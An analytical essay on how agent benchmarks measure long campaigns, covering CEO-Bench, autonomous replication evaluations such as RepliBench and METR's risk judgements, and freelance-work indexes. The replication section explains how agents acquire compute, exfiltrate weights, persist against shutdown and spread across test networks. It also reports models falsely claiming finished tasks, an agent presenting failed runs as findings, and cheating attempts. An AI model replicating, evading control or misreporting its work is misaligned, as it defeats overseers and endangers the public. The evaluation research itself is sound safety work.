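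Chen and colleagues found these settings by testing 24 strategies, which combined two price lists, two choices of customer group, three levels of spending and two cash reserves. They ran each strategy for the full 500 days on the same seed that the agents faced, and kept the best. An agent, by contrast, has to find good prices and customers within a single run while bearing the consequences of every mistake, and it carries nothing over to the next run.

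The strategy also had information that the agents lacked. It looks up the best advertising channel for its chosen group in the simulator's table and always uses it, whereas an agent has to work out the best channel from the company's sales records. The people who chose the 24 candidates had also designed the market.

So the $15.8 million doesn't show that simple rules manage a company better than AI models do. A fairer test would run the winning settings on new seeds, or give the agents 24 practice runs and let them keep their notes. Opus 4.8's best June run cost $213, so 24 practice runs at that price would cost about $5,000.

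The fixed strategy is more useful as a measure of what the market requires of an agent. It can earn more than any model earned in July, so on this seed an agent could reach that score without ever revising its strategy. An agent that falls short may have picked the wrong price or the wrong customers. But an agent can't know the right ones on the first day and has to explore to find them, whereas the fixed strategy's designers did that exploration for it.

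Better rules could show how much revising a plan increases earnings. An evaluator could tune one set of fixed rules and another that reacts to competitors, then run both on new seeds. If the fixed rules earn $10 million and the reactive ones $40 million, adapting increases earnings, and an agent that earns only $10 million is probably failing to adapt. If both earn $10 million, CEO-Bench is a weak test of adaptation, however complicated its market is.

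Chen and colleagues also estimate that the most anyone could earn is about $2.2 billion, and conclude that agents have a lot of room for improvement. They describe the figure as a rough calculation rather than a strategy that someone could carry out. It includes spending $40,000 a day on general product development, which would use up the starting cash by day 25, five days before the first customers pay. It also assumes that every large customer signs a contract. Results from people who had played the game, like those MerchantBench collected, would be a much better guide to what is possible.

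### Four measures of separate abilities

The researchers also tried to measure four abilities separately, which is more directly relevant to whether component skills explain success in a campaign. They mainly compared the leading models with the average of the rest.

| Ability | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Finding hidden information | The share of advertising money spent on the best channel for each customer group |
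| Forecasting | The error in predictions of the company's cash four weeks ahead |
| Adapting to change | The time until the word "competitor" appeared in the agent's files after a competitor's first improvement |
| Planning | How often the agent used the word "if" |

In June, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did better than the average of the other models on all four measures. The advertising measure is the most convincing, because the simulator has a best channel that the agent could discover. There are five channels, so an agent that chose at random would put 20% of its money into the best one, and most models put in less. They may have relied on general beliefs about where companies should advertise instead of checking their own sales records. However, an agent that tries every channel to find the best one also scores low at first.

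Forecasts are also easy to check, and Chen and colleagues sensibly compared them over the first four weeks, when most of the companies were still in business. But each agent was forecasting the results of its own decisions, and an agent that spends almost nothing can predict its cash balance very accurately. Asking every model to forecast from the same company's records would remove this problem.

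The two word counts are much weaker. An agent might mention competitors every week out of habit, or improve its product in response to one without using the word. Counting "if" gives the same credit to "if cash falls below $300,000, stop advertising" as to "check if the script worked", and an agent that writes longer notes will usually use the word more often. Even a real plan may not affect what an agent does, as when Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke its own rule on YC-Bench. It would be better to find each contingency plan in an agent's notes and check whether the agent followed it when the condition occurred.

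The comparison also includes only five models, which is too few to prove much. A correlation with final cash would have to exceed 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Adding models would not solve the larger problem that models that are stronger overall tend to do better on every measure, whatever causes their profits.

An evaluator could test what causes the gap between models by showing every agent the table of advertising channels that the fixed strategy used. If a weak agent then earned almost as much as a strong one, it had lacked a component skill, but if it still went bankrupt, there was another cause. The evaluator could then add accurate forecasts and measure how much of the gap remained when agents had both.

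Even final cash is a questionable measure of how well an agent ran the company. In their best June runs, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 finished with fairly similar amounts, but Opus 4.8 gained customers quickly, then lost them all partway through and relied on the money it had already earned. GPT-5.5 kept its customers to the end. Most buyers would pay more for GPT-5.5's company than the difference in cash suggests, because it still had customers.

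### Fifty days instead of 500

Chen and colleagues also ran a 50-day simulation and told the agents to maximise their cash by the end. The shorter period should help agents if they fail because they can't keep to a plan for 500 days. In the June version, only GPT-5.5 made a profit, and in the July version no tested model finished above its starting cash. The researchers conclude that most models are weak at coordinating decisions even toward a short-term goal.

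But 50 days may be too short for anyone to make a profit. In the calculation behind the $2.2 billion estimate, customers pay every 30 days, so there are 16 payment dates in the full simulation and only one in the first 50 days. Even the winning fixed strategy, which ends with $15.8 million, would almost certainly have well below $1 million on day 50. By then it would have spent about $330,000 on development and advertising. To recover that, it would need more than 13,000 monthly payments of $25 from customers it began advertising to only on day 20.

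But the agents knew about the deadline, and a good manager would have taken it into account. If no investment can pay back in time, a manager should spend as little as possible. An agent that finished with $980,000 may have understood this, while one that finished with $500,000 probably did not. Counting how many agents finished above $1 million doesn't distinguish between them.

The same issue arose in Andon Labs' 77-hour test of real businesses, where the cautious GPT-6.2 Astra came first after calculating that doing nothing would give the highest profit. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon Labs attributed this conclusion more to pessimism than to data. But the ranking proved the agent right, at least for a test that short.

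Running simple strategies through the same 50 days would settle the question for CEO-Bench. One should do nothing, and the others should come from a search for the best 50-day rules, tested on new seeds. If the best rules make a profit and the agents don't, the agents are making poor short-term decisions. If no rule beats doing nothing, 50 days is too short to earn a profit, and the agents' losses show only how much they overspent. GPT-5.5's profit in June suggests that the first case is possible, but that was one model in an earlier version.

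Another control would remove the delay at the start by having every agent take over the same established company on day 200, with its customers and records, and manage it for 50 days. An agent could still raise its cash by cancelling all product development just before the end, so the fixed strategy should then run each company for another 100 days before the cash is measured. Agents that did well in this test but badly over 500 days would show the kind of gap that the separate-ability view predicts.

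Chen and colleagues also varied the competition in runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Weakening the competitors generally made the task easier, and removing them made it much easier. The researchers take this as evidence that a changing market is a crucial part of the difficulty. But competitors in CEO-Bench also raise the quality that customers expect, which would make any company less profitable even if the rise were fully predictable. To isolate the effect of change, an evaluator could raise expectations by the same average amount on the first day and hold them there.

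### The same model in another harness

Most of the published results come from a minimal harness that Chen and colleagues wrote. It gives the agent a folder, a command line and tools for reading and editing files. At the start of each simulated week, it deletes the record of the agent's actions and keeps only the instructions and one file of notes. The researchers chose this design because two existing harnesses, OpenCode and Pi, had not managed the agent's context reliably enough over 500 days.

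They then ran Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, their developers' own programming harnesses. Both agents acted much less often and made less money. The researchers suspect that the harnesses' built-in instructions suit software development better than running a company, though they could not see all of the harnesses' code.

The drop in activity may not have caused the worse results. In June, Opus 4.8 averaged 10.9 turns a week to GPT-5.5's 34.7, yet its best run was better than GPT-5.5's. GLM 5.1 was the most active, with 51.5 turns a week, and went bankrupt in every run. The harnesses also differ in their instructions, their tools and how they shorten old text, so finding the cause would require changing one of these at a time.

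Small differences between harnesses matter more in a campaign than in a short test. The minimal harness clears the agent's history about 71 times in 500 days, and the agent loses whatever it has not written down. Suppose there is a 1% chance each time that it has failed to record something essential. A one-week test would hardly ever reveal the problem, but the agent would have only a 49% chance of getting through all 71 weeks without it. A harness that halved the weekly risk would raise that chance to 70% with no change in the model.

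A campaign score therefore measures the model and the harness together. Some leaderboards now list both, including Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of 122 professional tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 45.9% in a harness called ALE-Claw, and GPT-6 Astra is fourth with 42.6% in Codex. The harness could easily account for this difference of four tasks.

Fable 5's $47.1 million on CEO-Bench was partly the work of Opus 4.8. One of the three June runs ended early because Fable 5 refused to continue, and in the other two, some requests went to Opus 4.8 instead. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* shows how much such rerouting can affect a score. After Anthropic added a safety filter that sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, Fable 5's score on a programming test fell by about 10 points to 54.8%, though its scores on professional services tasks barely changed.

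This makes it harder to predict campaign results from component scores, because developers often report programming scores from the harness that suits their model best. If an evaluator measured an agent's forecasting in Codex and then ran the company in the minimal harness, part of the gap between prediction and result would come from the change of harness, and the evaluator could mistake it for good or poor long-term planning.

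## Autonomous replication: a campaign tested only in parts

Evaluators can run the whole campaign of a simulated start-up because nobody is hurt if it goes bankrupt. They can't responsibly do the same with autonomous replication, in which an AI system obtains computing power and money, copies itself and keeps running without human control. A full test would mean releasing such a system onto the internet. They have therefore tested parts of the campaign in controlled settings and drawn conclusions about the whole from the results.

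*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) proposes a definition of autonomous replication with four requirements. The system must be able to make money, turn money or other resources into more computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and recognise when a strategy is failing and switch to another. An evaluator can test the first three as stages, but the last applies to the whole campaign and is close to strategic coherence. The definition doesn't require the system to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because someone else might leak or steal them.

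### Twelve tasks in 2023

Kinniment and colleagues at ARC Evals, now called METR, built four agents, three with versions of GPT-4 and one with Claude. They gave each agent twelve tasks. One of the easiest was to find a password in a set of files, and a harder one was to get an open-weight language model running on a rented server. Human graders marked each of the 48 runs as complete, partly complete or not complete. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often made plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but they couldn't overcome the difficulties that came up.

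The researchers chose twelve tasks that were easier than replication, so that failure would be informative. An agent that could replicate under messy real conditions should be able to do most or all of them. They concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate. For most tasks, the researchers supplied any accounts the agent needed, because the agents often failed to open accounts themselves and that weakness would have hidden what they could do next.

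They didn't think the results could rule out replication by the next generation of models. The server task, at least, soon stopped being hard. Zhou and Freeman (2026) report in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that a model with only 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried.

### Milestones and expert help

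Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues, 2024) divides tasks that every agent fails into milestones to measure progress on them. Multiplying an agent's success rates on the milestones gives an estimate of its success rate on the whole task. An agent that passes each of five milestones 16% of the time should complete the task about once in 10,000 attempts. Running that many attempts would be impractical, but a few dozen at each milestone would give a usable estimate. Peng and colleagues later proposed a similar calculation to predict success in campaigns.

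Phuong and colleagues also measured how much help an agent needed from a human expert, in bits of information. If the agent proposes eight next actions and the expert picks one, the expert has supplied three bits, because 2³ = 8. An agent that needs ten such choices needs 30 bits. A successor that needs only 12 bits has improved a lot, even though both agents fail when they work alone. The researchers found no strong dangerous capabilities in the Gemini 1.0 models they tested, but noted early warning signs.

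*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared both estimates with agents' actual success rates and found errors that make a model look safer than it is. The milestone estimate was too low for many realistic tasks because it assumes that an agent must pass through the milestones the evaluator chose, and a real agent may reach the goal another way. The estimate from expert help was too low on every task. Treating 30 bits of help as a one-in-a-billion chance of success assumes that the agent picks at random from its own proposals, and most agents choose better than that.

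### RepliBench

AISI's *RepliBench*, from 2025, is the most detailed breakdown of the campaign. AISI worked backwards from successful replication to four capabilities it would require, then divided each capability into parts that could be tested. This produced 20 evaluations, each a family of related tasks. AISI gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in the text but 86 in the caption to its diagram. The agents worked in a sealed environment, with simulated versions of outside services where possible.

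| Capability | What the agent must do | Results for seven models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Get money and computing power | Good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency, and sometimes persuaded simulated people to give money, but always failed a simulated identity check |
| Obtaining model weights | Get its own weights out of a controlled system | Struggled against more realistic defences |
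| Replicating onto compute | Install working copies on new machines | Struggled |
| Persistence | Keep access to the machines and avoid human control for long periods | Struggled, especially to set up lasting deployments from scratch |

The best model had a pass@10 score above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on 9 of the 20 when AISI counted only the hardest versions. Pass@10 is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. For a single task, a score of 50% corresponds to a success rate of about 7% per attempt.

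An agent with such a score is far more likely to complete the whole campaign if it can retry failed stages. Suppose it has a 7% chance of success per attempt at each of four stages. If any failure ends the campaign, it will complete all four about once in 40,000 campaigns, but if it gets ten attempts at each stage, it will complete all four about 7% of the time. Real stages probably differ in whether they allow retries. A failed installation wastes a little time, while a failed identity check may get the account closed.

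Models may have failed some tasks for reasons other than lack of ability. AISI saw models claim to have finished tasks they had never started, skip subtasks that seemed ethically dubious, and refuse to continue after noticing that they were in a simulation. Kinniment and colleagues had handled refusals by editing the agent's text so that the agent continued. Without a step like this, a low score may reflect a model's good behaviour, which an attacker could remove by retraining the model.

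AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report gave results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were still best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at installing copies and keeping them running.

Agents that average 60% across the stages of a campaign can have very different chances of completing it. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time at each of four stages would complete all of them 13% of the time, if the stages are independent and it gets one attempt at each. An agent with rates of 95%, 90%, 30% and 25% has the same average but would complete all four only 6% of the time. For judging whether agents are getting closer to completing the whole campaign, it matters more whether the weakest scores are rising than whether the average is. AISI doesn't appear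 to have published RepliBench scores for models released in 2026.

### What one failed part rules out

AISI holds that models which can't do all of these tasks probably can't replicate, but that success on every task would not guarantee replication. The reason for the first claim is that an agent's chance of completing a campaign can't be higher than its chance of completing any part the campaign requires. For example, if an agent must pass an identity check and has a 2% chance of doing so in its only attempt, its chance of replicating is at most 2%.

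But an agent often has an alternative. Every model failed the identity check, and AISI concluded that they would face significant barriers to accessing the traditional financial system without human help. An agent with some money could hire that help, or it could avoid the financial system by using machines it hasn't paid for. If it has a 2% chance of passing the check and a 40% chance of getting computing power some other way, its chance of getting past this stage is 41%, so the identity check is a poor guide to whether the campaign will succeed.

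If the model is open-weight, the agent can skip one of the four parts. It doesn't need to get the weights out of a guarded system because anyone can download them. Kinniment and colleagues had anticipated this by leaving theft of the weights out of their definition.

An agent's failure on one part may also be reassuring only briefly, because a single new tool could remove the obstacle without any improvement in the agent's planning. AISI expected scores on the identity check to improve substantially with image generators released since its tests.

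### Spreading across test networks in 2026

Evaluators have since begun to test longer sections of the campaign in one run, though the word "replication" covers very different achievements. In late 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that two open-weight models had copied themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. According to *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, the models made running copies of themselves on a separate filesystem, and both were weaker than the best models of the time. In RepliBench, making such a copy would be a component skill.

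Palisade Research, a US organisation, tested a longer chain in 2026. Its agents had to break into a computer, copy a model onto it and use the copy to attack further machines. Euronews (2026) reports that the researchers planted security flaws in the targets. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the success rate on the whole chain rose within 12 months from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's.

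If the chain had four equally hard steps, success on the whole chain would rise from 6% to 81% when success per step slightly less than doubled, from about 49% to 95%, because the per-step rates multiply.

In his newsletter, Jack Clark multiplies the success rates for each stage of another study, in which an agent found weaknesses about 80% of the time, exploited them 53% of the time and copied itself 88% of the time. The product is about 37%. This is the correct overall rate if each figure counts only the attempts that passed the previous stage. If the researchers measured the stages separately, it is a forecast that still needs testing. The agent also had ready-made tools for copying itself, so the 88% partly reflects those tools.

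Zhou and Freeman, of Anthropic, come closest to comparing performance on individual steps with performance on the whole chain. They found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them, whereas GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole chain in simplified tests. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices on an isolated network in four of five runs, and seven in the fifth.

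The smaller models could have failed because they can't do some of the steps, or because the chance of error at each step compounds over the whole task. Their failures therefore aren't evidence that combining steps is a separate ability.

One result shows how separate tests can underestimate a campaign. When the system passed notes on earlier problems from one generation of copies to the next, the success rate for getting a model running rose from 45% to as much as 84%. A component test that starts each installation without notes would miss this improvement.

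These campaigns were still simplified. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that Anthropic had removed some security steps. GLM-5.2 was also spreading a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model rather than itself. For the spread to continue without GLM-5.2, the smaller model would have to do the same work. Zhou and Freeman expect that if models of up to 30 billion parameters keep improving at their historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026.

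### What passing every part leaves open

AISI points out in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score on RepliBench would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate. Testing the stages separately doesn't show whether the agent would do them in a workable order, notice that an earlier stage had gone wrong, or have enough money left for the next one.

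Suppose an agent passes one test by raising $200 and another by renting a server at $4 an hour. Although it passed both tests, the $200 would keep one copy running for only 50 hours. Running that copy for a year would cost about $35,000, more than twice what the best model earned in a simulated year on Vending-Bench 2. An evaluator could detect this shortfall by requiring the agent to pay for the server with the money it raised.

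Success also depends on how long each copy survives. For the number of copies to grow, each must on average produce more than one new copy before someone shuts it down. If an attempt succeeds 30% of the time, a copy that makes five attempts produces an average of 1.5 new ones, and the population grows. A copy that defenders find after two attempts produces an average of 0.6, and the population dies out, even though the component score is still 30%. Zhou and Freeman expect replicators on small devices to take days to double in number, which would give defenders some time. But they think such a system would be hard to shut down because it has no central point.

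A low score per attempt is also less reassuring when an agent can keep trying, as it could in the simulated network attacks. Kinniment and colleagues warned that the risk from a replicating system includes what it might do with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies.

### From a software time horizon to a judgement about replication

METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max less directly in November 2025. It estimated the model's 50% time horizon on software tasks at 2 hours and 42 minutes and projected OpenAI's progress six months ahead, rather than testing the parts of replication. The projection allowed for the possibility that OpenAI was already using stronger models internally. Its upper end, the 97.5th percentile, was 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR believed that most other projection methods would also give results below 20 hours.

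METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for "rogue replication", in which an AI system acquires and keeps the resources it needs to operate independently and avoids being shut down. It considered this very unlikely within the six months unless the trend broke. The conclusion also relied on statements from OpenAI that METR had not independently verified, for example that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities.

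No experiment connects 20 hours of software work to replication, so the 20-hour threshold is a matter of judgement. METR mainly argued that agents do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks, and that a replicating agent would also have to evade law enforcement and fraud prevention teams. Its example was agents that solved hour-long programming problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. In effect, METR treated the component score as an upper limit on what an agent could do in a campaign. That limit holds only while agents remain worse at campaigns than at tests, and Andon Labs has since found real vending machines too easy for its agents.

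The argument also requires a time horizon that METR can measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours if it counted attempts to cheat as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Only the first figure is below 20 hours, and its confidence interval extends to 40 hours. METR considered none of the figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and would not enable fully automated AI research.

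By then METR had also assessed agents that AI companies used internally. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concerns "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. This is consistent with the November judgement, since an agent inside a company may be able to use the company's computers instead of obtaining its own. The finding also resembles the RepliBench results, in which models did better at getting started than at keeping going. METR expected the limit on robustness to weaken substantially within months.

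### Thresholds in developers' safety policies

AI developers use such judgements to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Their policies set capability thresholds and require new precautions when a model approaches one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the threats they covered included autonomous replication.

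Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set a threshold of 50% aggregate success on a list of replication-related tasks. For a similar warning threshold later, Anthropic used five tasks that take an expert two to eight hours and counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. A model with a 7% success rate has about an even chance of passing such a task. A low bar is sensible for a warning, because a model that stays below it is probably well short of being able to replicate. A model that crosses it needs further study, but the result doesn't prove that it can replicate.

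Replication has since become less prominent. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, lists it as a research category rather than a tracked category with thresholds. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, automated research and misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. The last is the closest to replication. It applies to systems with extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. The main near-term concern is that these systems might sabotage the AI companies that use them.

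The policy no longer ties these thresholds to particular scores. Anthropic says it can't yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and instead recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems are safe. For misaligned AI, it accepts that this argument may at first rely heavily on what the systems can't do. A model's failures on component tests support that kind of argument. As models pass more of the tests, Anthropic expects developers to rely more on monitoring, restricted access and evidence about how their models behave. None of these policies binds someone who downloads an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 and runs it on their own machines.

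## General capability scores and paid work

Testing a model on every part of a campaign is slow, so forecasters often start from a single score for its overall ability. A prominent example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems). If one general capability drives success on both stages and campaigns, such a score should predict both. Paid work offers a check on the index because clients pay for finished projects rather than test answers.

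### Forty-one benchmarks on one scale

The best models solve nearly everything in a typical benchmark within one to three years, so no single benchmark can compare models released several years apart. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes an index that combines 41 benchmarks and estimates their relative difficulty from the scores of models that have taken more than one. Epoch AI's *Methodology* traces the approach to item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams.

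The method gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores change above and below that level. With a slope of 0.2, a model scores 73% if its capability is five points above the difficulty, 88% at ten points above and 95% at fifteen.

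Epoch AI gives GPT-5 mini an index score of 142.0. It scored 78% on a set of practice problems for a mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder benchmark. If both benchmarks had a slope of 0.2, their difficulties would be about 135.6 and 149.2. The formula then predicts that GPT-5 nano, with an index score of 138.8, will score 11% on FrontierMath. It scored 8%. Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from all the available results, so one unusual score has little effect.

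### How much one number leaves out

The formula represents each model with one number by assumption, so an index score is not evidence that a general capability exists. A better test is whether each model gets the same score in every field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indexes for fields such as mathematics and software engineering. These indexes keep each benchmark's estimated difficulty and slope but recalculate a model's capability from its results in one field.

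In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall and 167 in software engineering. Astra led in mathematics, where most benchmark tasks require an answer, but trailed in software engineering, where an agent usually has to change a working program.

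This reversal shows that a single score leaves something out, but it doesn't show that agent benchmarks fit the general score worse than question-and-answer ones. Astra's software score differs from its overall score by two points, and its mathematics score differs by four. Both gaps are small compared with the range of the index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2.

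The share of variation between models that one factor explains depends heavily on which models are in the sample. Suppose a model's score in one field typically differs from its general score by three points, about as much as the scores of Astra and Fable 5.1 do. In a broad sample whose general scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, general capability would account for 144/(144 + 9), or 94%, of the variation in that field. But the general scores of leading models are much closer together. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in late October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 169, GPT-6.1 Sol 168, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon 166. These five scores have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so general capability would account for only about 20% of the variation in that field among these models.

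A general capability factor can explain nearly all of the difference between a 2024 model and a 2026 model while revealing very little about which of two leading models is better suited to a particular job.

### Six models try to do Epoch AI's work

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the six models, including the two with the highest index scores, met the organisation's standard for employees.

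*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round that Epoch AI graded in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

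The researchers graded the work against a list of requirements they would also apply to an employee. A score of 100% meant that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest averages, at 65%. Hong and colleagues regard a task with that score as failed, because a person would still have to find and fix every mistake.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models' abilities. When asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style, Fable 5.1 included so much that the message was hard to see. The models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis.

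Misreading the experiment resembles the poor results on METR's judgment tasks, and may likewise reflect a missing component skill rather than the length of the job. Allowing only one attempt also makes the trial stricter than ordinary employment, where a manager comments on a first draft and the employee revises it.

The trial could also hide progress. Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task, which it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try. If evaluators drop each task once models can do it, "no model met the standard" could remain true for years while models take over more of the work. A forecaster would learn more from the number of tasks removed.

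### Judging 240 freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) cover a wider range of work in *Remote Labor Index*. They started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelancing website, and excluded those that require physical work, such as local photography, and those whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They then bought samples of past work from freelancers for an average of $41 each, and added a smaller number of projects from elsewhere. After several rounds of checks, 240 projects remained in 23 categories, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis.

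Each project consists of a brief, the input files and a professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and a few took more than 100 hours. An agent receives the brief and the files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

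Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists like Epoch AI's, but found that work could satisfy the items and still look unprofessional. They report that their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on overall judgments. Chance could explain this agreement, because nearly all the work was bad. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time.

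In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed six projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. GPT-5 completed four. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. Some videos were eight seconds long instead of eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to agents' inability to check their own work, especially when they had to look at a moving image or operate an interactive program. A short test could also reveal this weakness, so the low scores were not good evidence that agents have a separate problem with long projects.

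*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the best rate had risen to 15.8% by July 2026, achieved by Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. The set-up had also improved. Each agent had a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent criticised its work until the second agent had no more objections or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more, and $50 for the others. Some of the progress since 2025 is therefore due to the harness and the budget.

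The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge's ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking, but the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people passed 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture supposedly showed was malformed. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to notice this. A forecaster who relied on the AI judge would have known which model was better but overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold.

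Models did not succeed less often on projects that take people longer, so the Center for AI Safety could not sensibly calculate time horizons. Some work that takes professionals hours, such as digital art, takes a model minutes, while models still fail at some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music. Compounding alone would lower success on longer projects. It may still occur within each kind of work but be hidden because many of the long projects are in fields that suit the models. Plotting success against time separately for each category would help show whether it does.

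Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports an automation rate of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

An agent that scored 100% might still be unable to run a freelance business, because someone else has already found the client, agreed the price and written a complete brief. Mazeika and colleagues also left out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team. The remaining projects are large and leave many decisions to the agent, but they involve less strategy than running a simulated company.

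### Would the general scores have predicted the gap?

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 169 on the index and have about the same automation rate. Fable 5.2 scores 174 and has a higher automation rate, so ranking the models by general score gives the same order as ranking them by automation rate.

The index scores would also have predicted about 14 of the 20 percentage points by which Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5, with an index score of 150, completed 1.7% of the projects, so its odds of success were about 0.017. Astra scored 19 points higher and completed 21%, so its odds were about 0.27. The odds therefore rose roughly 15-fold, or about 15% per point. At that rate, Fable 5.2's five-point lead over Astra would slightly more than double the odds, to 0.55, which corresponds to an automation rate of 35%. The actual rate was 41.3%.

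The 35% forecast is rough because GPT-5 completed only four projects. Its true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.7% to 4.2%, which would move the forecast from 41% down to 30%. GPT-5 also ran in an older harness. If better software caused part of the 15-fold rise, each index point is worth less than 15%, and the forecast is too high. But Fable 5.2's result, based on 240 projects, has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so 35% is not a clear miss.

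General capability seems to explain most of the difference in how these three models perform on freelance projects. This supports the view that one capability drives success on both short tests and large pieces of work.

### A rank correlation with four models

The results on Vending-Bench 2 are different. The four models below have both index scores and year-end balances, though GPT-5.6 Sol's figures are approximate. Sol's index score was four points below Astra's when Lee compared them in September, and Astra earned about 60% more on Vending-Bench 2.

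| Model | Epoch Capabilities Index | Remote Labor Index | Vending-Bench 2 balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 41.3% | $9,628 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | about 21% | $15,515 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 | about 21% | $9,235 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 165 | – | about $9,700 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings match, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. It is the ordinary correlation between the models' ranks, with tied models given their average rank. By capability, Fable 5.2 ranks first, Astra and Opus 5.5 tie for second with a rank of 2.5 each, and GPT-5.6 Sol ranks fourth. By balance, Astra ranks first, GPT-5.6 Sol second, Fable 5.2 third and Opus 5.5 fourth. The correlation between the two rankings is −0.32.

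But if GPT-5.6 Sol had earned $100 less, it would have finished behind Fable 5.2 and the correlation would have been +0.32. Andon Labs' error margins for most leading models are at least $1,000. With only four models, even a perfect match between the two rankings would be weak evidence, because it would happen by chance one time in 24. A correlation of 0.5 would need about 16 models to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

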